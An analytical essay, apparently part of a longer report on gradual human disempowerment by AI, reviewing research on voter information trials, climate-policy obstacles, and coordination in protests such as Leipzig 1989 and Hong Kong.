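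In Benin, circulating information about legislators widely helped only when voters also had a reason to care about it. For *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium* (2017), Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues showed villagers videos that scored their legislator's attendance and committee work. Because voters mostly judge legislators by the roads, schools and gifts they bring home, some villages also saw a civics message with examples of why legislation matters, such as a health insurance scheme the legislature had failed to pass. In half of the 30 districts, 12 villages took part, and in the rest only one did. The researchers told people how many other villages were getting the information.

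Good scores raised the vote for the legislator's party by 4.3 points when villagers saw the civics message and many other villages were taking part. Without the civics message, good scores had no clear effect. In districts where only one village took part, good scores cut the party's vote by about 14 points, even with the message.

That last figure comes from fewer than 15 villages, and the researchers had not predicted it, but they offer a plausible explanation. Politicians can see how each village voted and can neglect those that supported someone else, so a village has little reason to change its vote alone. And some people think that a legislator who spends more time in parliament has less time to get them a road, so they see a good attendance record as bad news.

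Benin was one of the countries in Metaketa I, but its team added the civics message and wide circulation to the shared design. When several teams each make additions, one or two may seem to work by chance. This is less of a worry in Benin because the team predicted in advance that both of its additions would help.

### Letters in Chile and scorecards in Uganda

Politicians did lose votes because of bad news in Chile, though not because voters switched to their opponents. A week before the 2016 municipal elections, researchers mailed more than 128,000 letters about the test results of local public schools, which mayors oversaw. The letters went to every voter at 400 randomly chosen polling stations in 59 large municipalities. The information was probably new to most of them. *Punishing Mayors Who Fail the Test* (Cox, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey in which 60% of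 people with a school-age child said they knew the school's latest score, but when asked for a rough figure, 80% did not know it.

The final results, reported in VoxDev's *How do voters respond to information on local politicians’ performance?* (2024), show that a drop in school quality from the 75th to the 25th percentile of municipalities cut turnout by 1.35 percentage points and the mayor's support by 1.23 points, while the main challenger gained nothing. With about 330 registered voters at each polling station, that is roughly four people per station who stayed home but would otherwise have voted, nearly all of them for the mayor.

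Half of the letters compared local schools with those in the average municipality and half with those in the best one, but only the comparison with the average had a significant effect. Good results did not help the mayor, which is the reverse of the pattern in Mexico.

A Ugandan trial started much earlier in the politicians' term. An organization called ACODE scored district councillors from 0 to 100 each year on how well they carried out their legal duties. It always gave the scores to local politicians and officials, but voters rarely heard about them. For a randomly chosen half of the councillors, ACODE also held hundreds of community meetings in late 2013 and late 2014, ahead of the 2016 election, and followed them up with posters, calendars and text messages.

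*The Effect of Sustained Transparency on Electoral Accountability* (Grossman, Michelitch and Prato, 2020) reports that presenting councillors' performance scores at community meetings raised the chance of re-election by over 6 percentage points for those with above-median scores and cut it by over 9 points for the rest. *Regular and sustained information on incumbent performance improves electoral accountability* (Purohit) gives smaller figures for the same trial, a rise of 2 to 5 points and a fall of 7. The size of the effects is therefore uncertain. The trial covered 396 councillors, and only about 100 had both low scores and community meetings, so a 9-point fall in that group is about nine councillors. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge that they had less statistical power than they wanted.

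Much of the change happened before anyone voted. Purohit reports that low-scoring councillors were 7.7 percentage points less likely to seek re-election, and that their parties were 10.6 percentage points less likely to renominate them. Where a low scorer's party was strong locally, about one more challenger entered the race. Leaflets delivered a week before the election would arrive too late to affect these decisions.

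These responses suggest that the scores mattered to people who expected voters to act on them. According to EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*, publishing the scores worked better in more competitive seats, and hardly at all in very safe ones. The information helped because councillors could lose their jobs to a challenger, so citizens could punish poor performance as well as complain about it.

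### Why bad news can fail

Reports of misspending may help an incumbent's party if voters expected worse. The 2015 Mexican leaflets reported that mayors had misspent an average of 21% of a fund for poor communities. Yet Reardon, in *When Does Information about Corruption Help or Hurt Incumbent Parties?*, reports that the leaflets raised the vote for the mayor's party by about two points. A resident who had assumed that the mayor misspent 40% would find 21% reassuring. The leaflets also made voters less uncertain about the mayor, which probably made the mayor's party look like the less risky choice. Although voters started with a very low opinion of their mayors, they did respond to the facts. Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2022), in *Priors rule*, found that mayors' parties gained less when the audit was worse.

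Information may also leave votes unchanged because the alternative looks no better. Suppose a voter thinks the mayor misspends 10% and a rival would misspend 30%. If she learns that the mayor actually misspends 25%, she can believe it, be angry about it and still sensibly vote for the mayor.

In their 2025 paper, Arias and colleagues tested the effect of comparing the mayor's party with other parties. Half of the leaflets added the average figure for towns that other parties governed in the same state. In the city of Guanajuato, residents learned that their own government had misspent 28%, compared with 4% in those towns. The researchers expected the comparison to reduce votes for mayors' parties, because most of them compared poorly with the others. It had no detectable effect on people's opinions of the mayor's party or on how they voted. The 95% interval for its effect on the vote runs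 from −0.9 to 1.9 points.

The lack of a better alternative cannot be the whole explanation in Mexico. Voters without leaflets already thought the mayor's party somewhat worse than its main challenger. The researchers suspect that people found the comparison confusing, or doubted they could learn much about a party's local candidates from its record in another town. They point to Senegal, where voters did use comparisons with their own district's past.

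The same paper tested public delivery. In half of the areas with leaflets, someone walked the streets with a loudspeaker, announcing that the neighbours were getting the information too. The researchers expected this to strengthen the leaflets' effect by helping voters to coordinate, but if anything the loudspeaker weakened the effect. Compared with quiet delivery, it changed the vote for the mayor's party by between −2.8 and 0.4 points. In Benin, too, showing the video at a village screening worked no better than showing it to people at home.

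Public information may still help in some settings. People in the loudspeaker areas were only about six points more likely than others to remember hearing one, and they were no more likely to report agreeing with neighbours on how to vote. When Dunning and colleagues pooled three Metaketa trials of public delivery, they found a large effect for good news, although it came mostly from one trial. Reaching most of a town through Facebook may also have more effect than using a loudspeaker.

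Politicians can also try to counter the information. Grossman and colleagues list trials in which politicians discredited it, stopped people from distributing it, or bought more votes to offset it. The vote buying happened in the Philippines, where researchers had given out flyers about a development fund that mayors controlled. In Mexico, the leaflet teams received threats as soon as they entered two municipalities, and the researchers had to replace both municipalities.

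Cruz (2019) describes another Philippine trial, in which voters learned what candidates had promised to do. The voters changed their beliefs and gave policy more weight, but buying votes was still the cheaper way to win them over, so candidates have little reason to campaign on their promises.

Retaliation explains only some of the failures, because Dunning and colleagues also found no effect in places where politicians showed no sign of fighting back. Politicians who pay for votes also evidently still need them, which might eventually not be true of a government funded by AI.

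### From one mayor to a diffuse loss of influence

Voters in these trials could act on the information fairly easily, because it was about a politician or party they could soon vote against. Gradual disempowerment, however, has no single culprit. For example, the insurer, its AI supplier, its rivals and several hundred legislators are each partly responsible for what happens to the claims handlers, and most of them are not on any one voter's ballot.

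Voters also seem reluctant to draw broad conclusions from local facts. Andrés Manuel López Obrador campaigned against corruption and was elected president of Mexico on the same day as the municipal elections. The Facebook ads had no significant effect on votes for him, even where they reported bad audits. If people do not connect a town's misspent money with a national campaign against corruption, they may not connect a neighbour's lost job with a decline in everyone's bargaining power.

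In other ways, the trials may understate what information could do. Mexican voters had made up their minds about corruption long ago, and the 2015 leaflets had more effect on those whose beliefs were less firm. Probably fewer people have made up their minds about losing influence to AI. That subject is also more personal than a legislator's attendance record.

The trials also measured only electoral results, so they would not detect a change in someone who reads about AI and joins a union but votes as before. Leaflets are a poor test of the investigative tools that Hadshar wants, which might work without reaching most voters. The Ugandan trial gives her some support, because part of its effect came from the decisions of party leaders and challengers. But they were responding to an election they thought they could lose.

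A campaign about disempowerment could follow the more successful trials and focus on a decision that someone on the ballot controls. For instance, a council might let an AI system refuse housing benefit without a human check. Campaigners could publish the number of unchecked refusals every year from the start of the council's term, compare it with the previous term, and name the councillors who voted for the policy. This would cover only the small part of the problem that voters can still remedy directly.

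A broader campaign could do harm if people responded like voters in Chile, who punished bad mayors by staying at home. That at least reduced the mayors' support. People who learned that their influence was shrinking, and saw nobody to vote for or against, might also stay at home and so give up some of the influence they still had.

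## Why wide concern about climate change has not brought matching action

Climate change is a better guide than a leaflet in the week before an election to what extensive public information can do, because scientists and campaigners have been explaining it for decades and most people now accept it. Like the loss of influence to AI, it has no single culprit whom people can vote out. Governments have acted on it, but much less than people say they want. Researchers have blamed selfish countries, powerful industries and the public's mistaken belief that few others care.

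### What people say they would do

In 2021 and 2022, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries about global warming as part of the Gallup World Poll. They found that 89% of respondents wanted their government to do more, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. The economists discuss the results with Evans (2024) in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*.

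People can tell a pollster they would give money and then never give it, so the economists compared answers to the question with real donations. They asked it of about 2,000 Americans, who also divided some money between themselves and a climate charity. Those who had said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than the others, so the answers do predict real giving to some extent. But giving away part of a windfall is easier than giving up wages every month, and nobody ran the same check in the other 124 countries.

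The world average also hides differences in willingness between countries. According to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024), 83% of people in Bangladesh said they would give 1% of their income, compared with only 48% in Britain and the United States, where the average person emits far more.

The economists then asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give 1%. The average guess was 43, too low in every country. The economists call this underestimate pluralistic ignorance. But some of the gap may be realism. If many of the 69% who said they would give would not do so, a guess of 43 could be closer to what people would do than to what they say.

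### What happened to emissions

Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report described in *UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025). The 2026 edition of the report revised that estimate upward and put emissions for 2025 slightly below it, at 58.4 billion tonnes. The drop is too small to show that emissions have stopped rising, as *UNEP* (Carbon Brief, 2026) explains.

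UNEP also projects how much the world will warm this century. The table compares the projections in its last two reports with projections from 2015, when countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

| Assumption | Projection in 2015 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Countries keep their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

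UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) said that projected warming under countries' pledges had fallen by about a degree since 2015, and credited the commitments that the Paris Agreement inspired. With the 2026 projection, the fall is between 0.4 and 0.9 degrees. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) attributes the setback to the United States leaving the agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Projected warming under current policies has still fallen by more than a degree.

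Concern may have contributed to that fall, but it is hard to say how much. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, partly because they became so cheap, though government subsidies helped lower their price. In the global survey, countries where more respondents thought people in their country should fight global warming had also passed more climate laws. The correlation was weak (0.20), and the laws came before the survey, so the laws may have shaped opinion.

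The effort remains far too small. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Current pledges would cut global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, but a 45% cut is necessary for the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments at the November 2026 climate talks failed to agree on a proposed "pact".

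Britain shows that public concern about climate change can lead to action that continues after concern declines. Our World in Data reports that 82% of Britons were concerned about global warming in 2005–06, but only 60% in the early 2010s, after the financial crisis. In 2008, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set legally binding limits on emissions. The Act stayed in force while concern was low, and emissions kept falling overall, partly because of the recession and European limits on coal plants.

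### Free-riding between countries

Suppose each tonne of emissions a country cuts prevents £100 of damage worldwide, but only £10 of it at home. The first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more. A self-interested government stops when the next tonne would cost more than £10, although the world would gain from further cuts costing up to £100 a tonne. If every government does this, they all cut too little, however well their citizens understand the problem.

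Political scientists have long explained weak climate policy in this way, as Melnick notes. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that the evidence for the theory is weak compared with its influence. They say the theory implies that governments will match one another's efforts, and will do little without a treaty that restrains free-riders. Governments seem to do neither. For example, when the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union had a good excuse to give up too, but it opened a carbon market in 2005.

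Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, challenged this argument. The £10 example shows one problem with it. That government makes some cuts without any treaty and ignores what other countries do, yet it is plainly free-riding. So the European carbon market doesn't refute the theory, since it might only show that some cuts were worth making anyway. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, replied that evidence for free-riding was still missing. That complaint is fair, because the theory is compatible with both action and inaction.

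Experiments on public opinion give the free-rider theory little support. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments across ten major emitting countries. One country's pledge raised support for ambitious policy in other countries only if the pledge was unconditional. A free-rider would have no reason to do more after hearing that another country will cut its emissions regardless. The public evidently doesn't reason this way, though finance ministries might.

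### Organized losers

A second explanation is that the people who would lose from climate policy are better organized than those who would gain. Suppose a new rule would cost a coal company £50 million and benefit ten million households by £20 each. Together, the households would gain four times what the company lost. But the company would be willing to spend £10 million on lobbyists, while few households would give up a weekend for £20. Households also free-ride on each other's efforts, as countries do.

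Aklin and Mildenberger think this kind of conflict within countries over who gains and who loses explains climate policy better than free-riding between countries does. Both explanations can be true, however. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes fossil fuel producers who face concentrated costs from climate action and lobby against it. If they succeed, their country looks like a free-rider to other countries.

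Leah Stokes followed such conflicts through several American states in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). In 2008, Ohio's legislators voted almost unanimously to make utilities get more of their power from renewable sources. Utilities and their allies fought the law for years. In 2019, the legislature cut the requirement by about a third and made customers subsidize nuclear and coal plants. Opponents of the new law tried to force a referendum, but its supporters ran adverts linking the petition to the Chinese government, and the petition didn't get enough signatures.

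Prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House. After his arrest in 2020, the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies but did not restore the renewables requirement. So public knowledge of the bribery reversed part of the damage. That knowledge came from investigators who could tap phones and bring charges, which ordinary voters can't do.

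In 2018, voters in Washington State rejected a fee on carbon emissions by about 57% to 43%, after oil companies spent more than $30 million opposing it. The advertising may have changed voters' minds, or they may not have wanted to pay more for petrol. The legislature created a carbon market anyway in 2021, and in 2024, 62% of voters chose to keep it rather than repeal it.

Andre and his colleagues told Evans that support in their survey does not amount to support for any specific policy. An OECD survey of 40,000 people in 20 countries, which Our World in Data describes, helps explain why. Support for a policy depended on whether people thought it would cut emissions, leave them worse off or hurt the poorest most. The researchers also found that a video about how particular policies would work raised support more than one about the effects of climate change, and that showing both raised it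 most. The experiment measured opinions rather than votes, but it suggests a weakness in campaigns that only raise the alarm, because people who already believe there is a problem may need to understand how the proposed policies would work.

### Thinking that nobody else cares

The third explanation is that people underestimate how many others would give. In the survey, 69% said they would give, but the average guess was 43%. People are more willing to contribute to a common cause if they expect others to do so. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that the person was willing to give. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the willing share by about 12 points, from 69% to 81%.

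That is probably too optimistic, because the cause can also run the other way. People who would give 1% may assume that others would too. And 69% is already a large majority, so a shortage of willing people does not seem to be the main obstacle.

In a 2022 working paper, Andre and his colleagues tested whether correcting people's guesses about how others respond to global warming changes what they do themselves. They told some Americans either how many of their fellow citizens try to fight global warming or how many think that people should. Most had guessed too low. Everyone then divided $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions, and the researchers carried out some of these choices with real money. Each fact raised donations modestly, and support for climate policies rose too. The effects were strongest among people who doubted that global warming was real or dangerous,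 whom campaigners usually find hardest to reach.

A larger study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) was less encouraging. It tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants learned what share of their compatriots see climate change as a global emergency. All participants could then do a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page they completed. None of the interventions led people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer, perhaps because they had already spent time on the intervention.

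Information about other people can change everyday behaviour. Hunt Allcott (2011) found that letters comparing American households' energy use with their neighbours' cut electricity use by about 2%. But those letters were about what the neighbours did, not what they supported. No experiment seems to have shown that correcting people's beliefs about how much others support climate action reduces a country's emissions.

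Correcting underestimates of public support for climate action might do more good if the correction reached politicians. Our World in Data cites a study of the United States and China in which influential people also underestimated that support. A legislator who thinks voters don't care about climate change has little reason to defy a utility that opposes climate policy, so pluralistic ignorance could strengthen organized groups that stand to lose from such policy. Pluralistic ignorance differs from preference falsification, in which people misstate their own views under pressure, although each can reinforce the other.

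Distributive conflict has the most direct evidence of the three explanations, because investigators and historians can trace who lobbied, what they spent and which law changed. Free-riding probably matters too, but it is harder to detect. The perception gap is large and well measured, but correcting it has so far had small effects on behaviour.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

If distributive conflict is the main obstacle on climate, it is likely to be an obstacle on AI too. The insurer has good reason to fight a rule requiring human sign-off, while each customer would gain only a little from it. Someone who puts bargaining power first could point out that most people have accepted the climate problem for years, yet companies with similar reasons to oppose climate rules have still won many of the fights.

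Free-riding is less of a worry with disempowerment than with climate change. When Norway cuts its emissions, most of the benefit goes to foreigners, but most of the benefit of keeping Norwegian citizens influential stays in Norway. Countries may still race one another to adopt AI, but that is a different problem.

The biggest difference between the two problems is that disempowerment weakens the people who would have to solve it, by making governments and employers need them less. A drought that ruins a farmer's harvest leaves her with the same vote as before. Climate change can weaken people indirectly, for example by driving them from their homes, but it doesn't work by making them less needed.

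This matters because climate campaigners have been able to lose and try again. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law each year. Over 20 years, its chance of winning at least once is about 88%. If the yearly chance starts at 10% but shrinks by a fifth every year, the chance over 20 years is only about 40%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the first five years. These numbers are invented, but they show why patience is a much better strategy for climate change than for human disempowerment.

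Cheap solar panels have also made climate action easier and created companies that lobby for it, whereas cheaper AI makes keeping people in their jobs relatively more expensive for employers.

Climate change is a favorable test of the idea that understanding should come first, because people kept their votes and jobs, had decades to act and were helped by falling prices. They still achieved only part of what they said they wanted. A supporter of the idea can answer that without public concern there might have been no laws, and that the British law kept working after concern fell. People who want to win binding rules on AI early hope those rules would last in the same way. But Ohio's law had broad support when it passed, and its opponents still gutted it, though they needed 11 years and a bribery scheme. An AI company that wanted to overturn a rule on human sign-off would face voters who had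 lost some of their influence since the rule was passed.

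## When private discontent becomes collective action

People underestimate how many others would pay to fight climate change, but correcting that mistake has so far changed behaviour only a little. Correcting similar mistakes may have more effect on protest, because someone who marches against a government is much safer in a crowd of 70,000 than in a crowd of 70, whereas a donation to a climate charity does the same good whether or not the neighbours give. Potential protesters therefore have a strong reason to care what others are about to do. A population can be unhappy for years without acting, then protest in large numbers within weeks, even though it has learned little new about its government.

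### What a public event adds

In *Rational Ritual*, Michael Chwe (2001) imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend outside shouts to them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. Both hear the shout, but if neither can tell whether the other heard it, both may stay on the bus. If their eyes meet as the friend shouts, each knows that the other heard, and they get off.

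Chwe calls this a coordination problem, because each person wants to take part only if others do. It is easier to solve than free-riding on climate change, because people only need reason to expect each other to act, and nobody's wishes have to change.

In Chwe's account, public ceremonies and rallies provide those grounds because people in the audience can see each other watching. This would explain some features that add nothing to the message. Seating people in a circle facing inward lets everyone check that the others are paying attention, and repeating a line makes each listener surer that the rest have heard it. The effect doesn't always help the organizers. Authorities gathered crowds at public executions to frighten them, but the crowds sometimes freed the prisoner.

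Chwe's most relevant example for gradual disempowerment is Egyptian bread. The price of a loaf had not changed for many years when President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, and major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Shoppers could notice the smaller loaves, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

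People mostly lose influence to AI gradually, the way Egyptians lost bread. If the insurer sacked all its claims handlers at once, they would meet in the car park and see how angry everyone was. They don't get that chance if it stops replacing those who leave.

People may not need to reason through endless layers of "she knows that I know" to recognize common knowledge, since a moment of eye contact is enough on the bus. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* reports that people are highly sensitive to whether something is common knowledge. That sensitivity may also help explain why Facebook ads in Mexico had a larger effect on votes when they reached most of a town.

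### Two nearly identical crowds

Even when people can see each other, whether they act can depend on very small differences between them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Mark Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

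If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter warns that we can't safely infer people's preferences from a crowd's behavior.

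The same thing can happen in more realistic crowds. Let *r* be the share of people who have joined so far, and *F*(*r*) the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. In the next round, the share who have joined is *F*(*r*), and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the riot stops at about 4% of the crowd, but if it is 13 points, practically everyone joins. No opinion poll could reliably tell those two crowds apart in advance.

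Real people also act on impulse, which makes these outcomes less fragile. In the second crowd, if a second person threw a stone on a whim, there would be two rioters and everyone else would follow. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of such randomness can make collective behaviour more predictable, although it does not reveal people's thresholds to an observer.

### Hidden preferences

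People under a repressive government have good reason to hide their thresholds. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A shopkeeper who hates the ruling party may put its flag in his window because his neighbours have, and his flag is one reason they keep theirs up.

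This is why revolutions can surprise even the people who take part in them. In Granovetter's second crowd, suppose the police insult one of the two people with a threshold of 2, and her threshold falls to 1 without her telling anyone. The next time someone breaks a window, all 100 people riot, and the insult that made the difference was too small for anyone to have reported.

The revolution may look inevitable afterwards, because people now talk openly about grievances they used to hide. Some will also exaggerate how much they opposed the old government, since that is now the safe thing to say. This makes Kuran's theory hard to test, because researchers mostly learn about hidden opposition after the revolution, from people with new reasons to misstate it.

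### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

In East Germany, people had a regular opportunity to see how many others would act. A congregation had met for peace prayers on Mondays at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig since the early 1980s. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* describes a gathering there on 4 September 1989, where banners called for an open country with free people. Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations from 25 September to 18 December.

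The table shows how some of the crowds grew. Estimates vary, sometimes by many thousands.

| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout | What people could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Some people would demand freedom in public |
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | Thousands would march through the city |
| 2 October | 10,000–20,000 | The marches were growing despite police violence |
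| 9 October | 70,000 | The security forces might not shoot |
| 16 October | Over 100,000 | Many people had been waiting for it to look safer |
| 6 November | Over 300,000 | Opposition was no longer confined to a minority of activists |

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann treats 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which each march revealed something that people had known only separately. One marcher might know about pollution from a chemical plant and another about an informer at work. Both could see from a large turnout that many other people had their own reasons to be angry.

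In her theory, a march has more effect when it is larger than expected and when moderates join it. The public would learn much more from a march of five hundred dentists and tram drivers than from one of five hundred known dissidents, because everyone expected the dissidents to come.

In Lohmann's explanation, people learn from the marches how bad the government is, while in Kuran's they learn how many others already oppose it. Either kind of learning would make the crowds grow, so turnout alone can't show which mattered more. If Lohmann is right, the protests improved people's understanding of the government, as supporters of organizing would expect.

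But Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) stress in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that no group organized the gathering of 9 October. In *East Germany 1989*, Gareth Dale describes their finding that opposition groups did little to get others to protest. His own impression was that members of those groups were considerably more likely than other people to attend, though he accepts that the research was extensive. He also quotes a leader of the opposition group New Forum, who remembered that people wanted to join but very few would take on political work.

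Still, because of the church, anyone in Leipzig who wanted to protest knew where to go and on which day, so nobody had to risk arrest by sending out invitations.

Opp also thinks protesters took part because they overestimated their own influence. He and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their actions would make a difference. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, which could have changed how they remembered their hopes. Opp replies that surveys are still better evidence of protesters' attitudes than her formal model. He is right that a model can't show what people thought, but a survey taken a year later is also poor evidence of it.

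### When soldiers obey

On 9 October, Leipzig's marchers had good reason to expect violence. In a letter published in the local newspaper, a militia commander had threatened to stop the protests with weapons, and thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city. Six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, issued an appeal for calm that went out over the city's loudspeakers. Local commanders asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and pulled their forces back, one month before the Berlin Wall opened.

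The size of the crowd probably influenced that decision, but size had not been enough in 1953. Lohmann notes that 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt that June, more than marched in Leipzig on any Monday, and that it was violently suppressed. Soviet tanks played a large part in suppressing it, but in 1989 the Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

Beijing gives the clearest contrast, because its protests took place in the same year. They began in April, and by mid-May about a million people were on the streets. After the government declared martial law, residents surrounded army convoys and kept them out of the city centre for two weeks. On the night of 3 June, the army forced its way in and fired on the crowds, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

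The people of Beijing had coordinated at least as well as the people of Leipzig, but they did not have enough bargaining power to stop the government from using force. One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into the city, so the government replaced him and found other units that would go. East Germany's leaders had fewer options. They could not count on Soviet help, and they were losing workers as tens of thousands of people left through Hungary that autumn.

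Coordination can give people some bargaining power, since it is harder to order an attack on 70,000 people than on 700. But this depends on someone having to give the order and others to carry it out. With automated weapons, an attack would not depend on people who might hesitate, as the commanders in Leipzig did, or refuse, as Xu did.

### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Historical cases can't show what would have happened if people had known each other's opinions earlier. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this directly with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room had agreed.

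The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the app, and hearing it raised that share by 9 percentage points. The increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. About 16% of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the uninformed group. About 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1% in the uninformed group. The study was too small to tell whether more wives had found jobs.

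A second experiment involved about 300 women looking for one-day survey work. They could make calls from home or earn 20% more by interviewing people in shopping malls. When the company told them before they chose that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, the share who chose the mall job rose by 15 percentage points from 18%.

These effects are much larger than those in the climate experiments. One reason may be that the men had rarely discussed the subject, so their beliefs about each other were easy to correct. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate this support. But it finds a very different pattern for questions about how women's jobs affect their families, so a man who agrees with the general statement may still have doubts about his own household.

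People outside Saudi Arabia make the same mistake. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% thought most white people in their area did.

A Saudi husband could also act on the news by himself. If he were the only husband to sign his wife up, he might face gossip, but the app would still work. A protester who acts alone achieves much less and risks more.

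### Raising expected turnout in Hong Kong

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked university students whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after it, they asked who had gone.

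Students who had guessed below 17% became less likely to march once they heard the truth, even though they raised their estimates of turnout by about 4.5 points. If students took courage from each other, this group should have become more likely to march.

| First guess | Did the researchers tell them the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
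| Above 17% | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

The students who had guessed too high lowered their estimates by about 9.5 points and became more likely to march. The result for those who had guessed too low is weaker, and significant only at the 10% level. Very few students marched, so the finding depends on 37 people. Still, turnout in both groups moved opposite to expectations, and the combined result would be unlikely to arise by chance.

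A small model of Lohmann's shows why this can be sensible. Ten people want a new government, and a revolt succeeds if at least three of them join. Someone who cares only about the result has a reason to join only if her joining might decide it, and it does so when exactly two of the other nine join. If each of the others has a 10% chance of joining, the chance that she decides the result is 17%. It rises to 31% if each has a 22% chance, but falls to 7% if each has a 50% chance. Hearing that more people will come should therefore encourage her while the revolt is short of people and discourage her once it has plenty.

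Cantoni and colleagues suggest other reasons. Students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. Some may have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which is easier when few people turn up. The researchers expect the opposite pattern in a one-off uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, where a larger crowd mostly makes each person safer. Leipzig's marches were regular, like Hong Kong's, but East Germany tolerated far less dissent than Hong Kong did in 2016.

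The experiment also didn't test common knowledge, because each student got the figure privately and couldn't know how many others had received it. An announcement to a full lecture hall might have had a different effect.

### What Chinese censors removed

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the one-child policy to a popular video game.

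Censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control. Harsh criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to be removed, and during these events censors removed support for the government as well as criticism. According to Lantern's summary, censorship rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts of discussion about such events and fell slightly during bursts about policy or other news.

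The two kinds of post can be hard to tell apart. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes a sharp rise in censorship after police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011. Gary King attributes the rise to the risk of protest, but Ai was also a famous critic of the government. The study also covers only posts that human censors removed, because it couldn't count those that automatic filters had blocked or that people had been too frightened to write.

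Even so, the pattern fits Chwe's account. A thousand people complaining separately about a corrupt mayor threaten him less than a hundred who know they will all be outside his office on Friday.

King and colleagues report that in 2011 individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors, who mostly read posts by hand. AI can now do much of that reading, so a government could monitor more conversations while relying on fewer human censors, who might sympathize with the writers.

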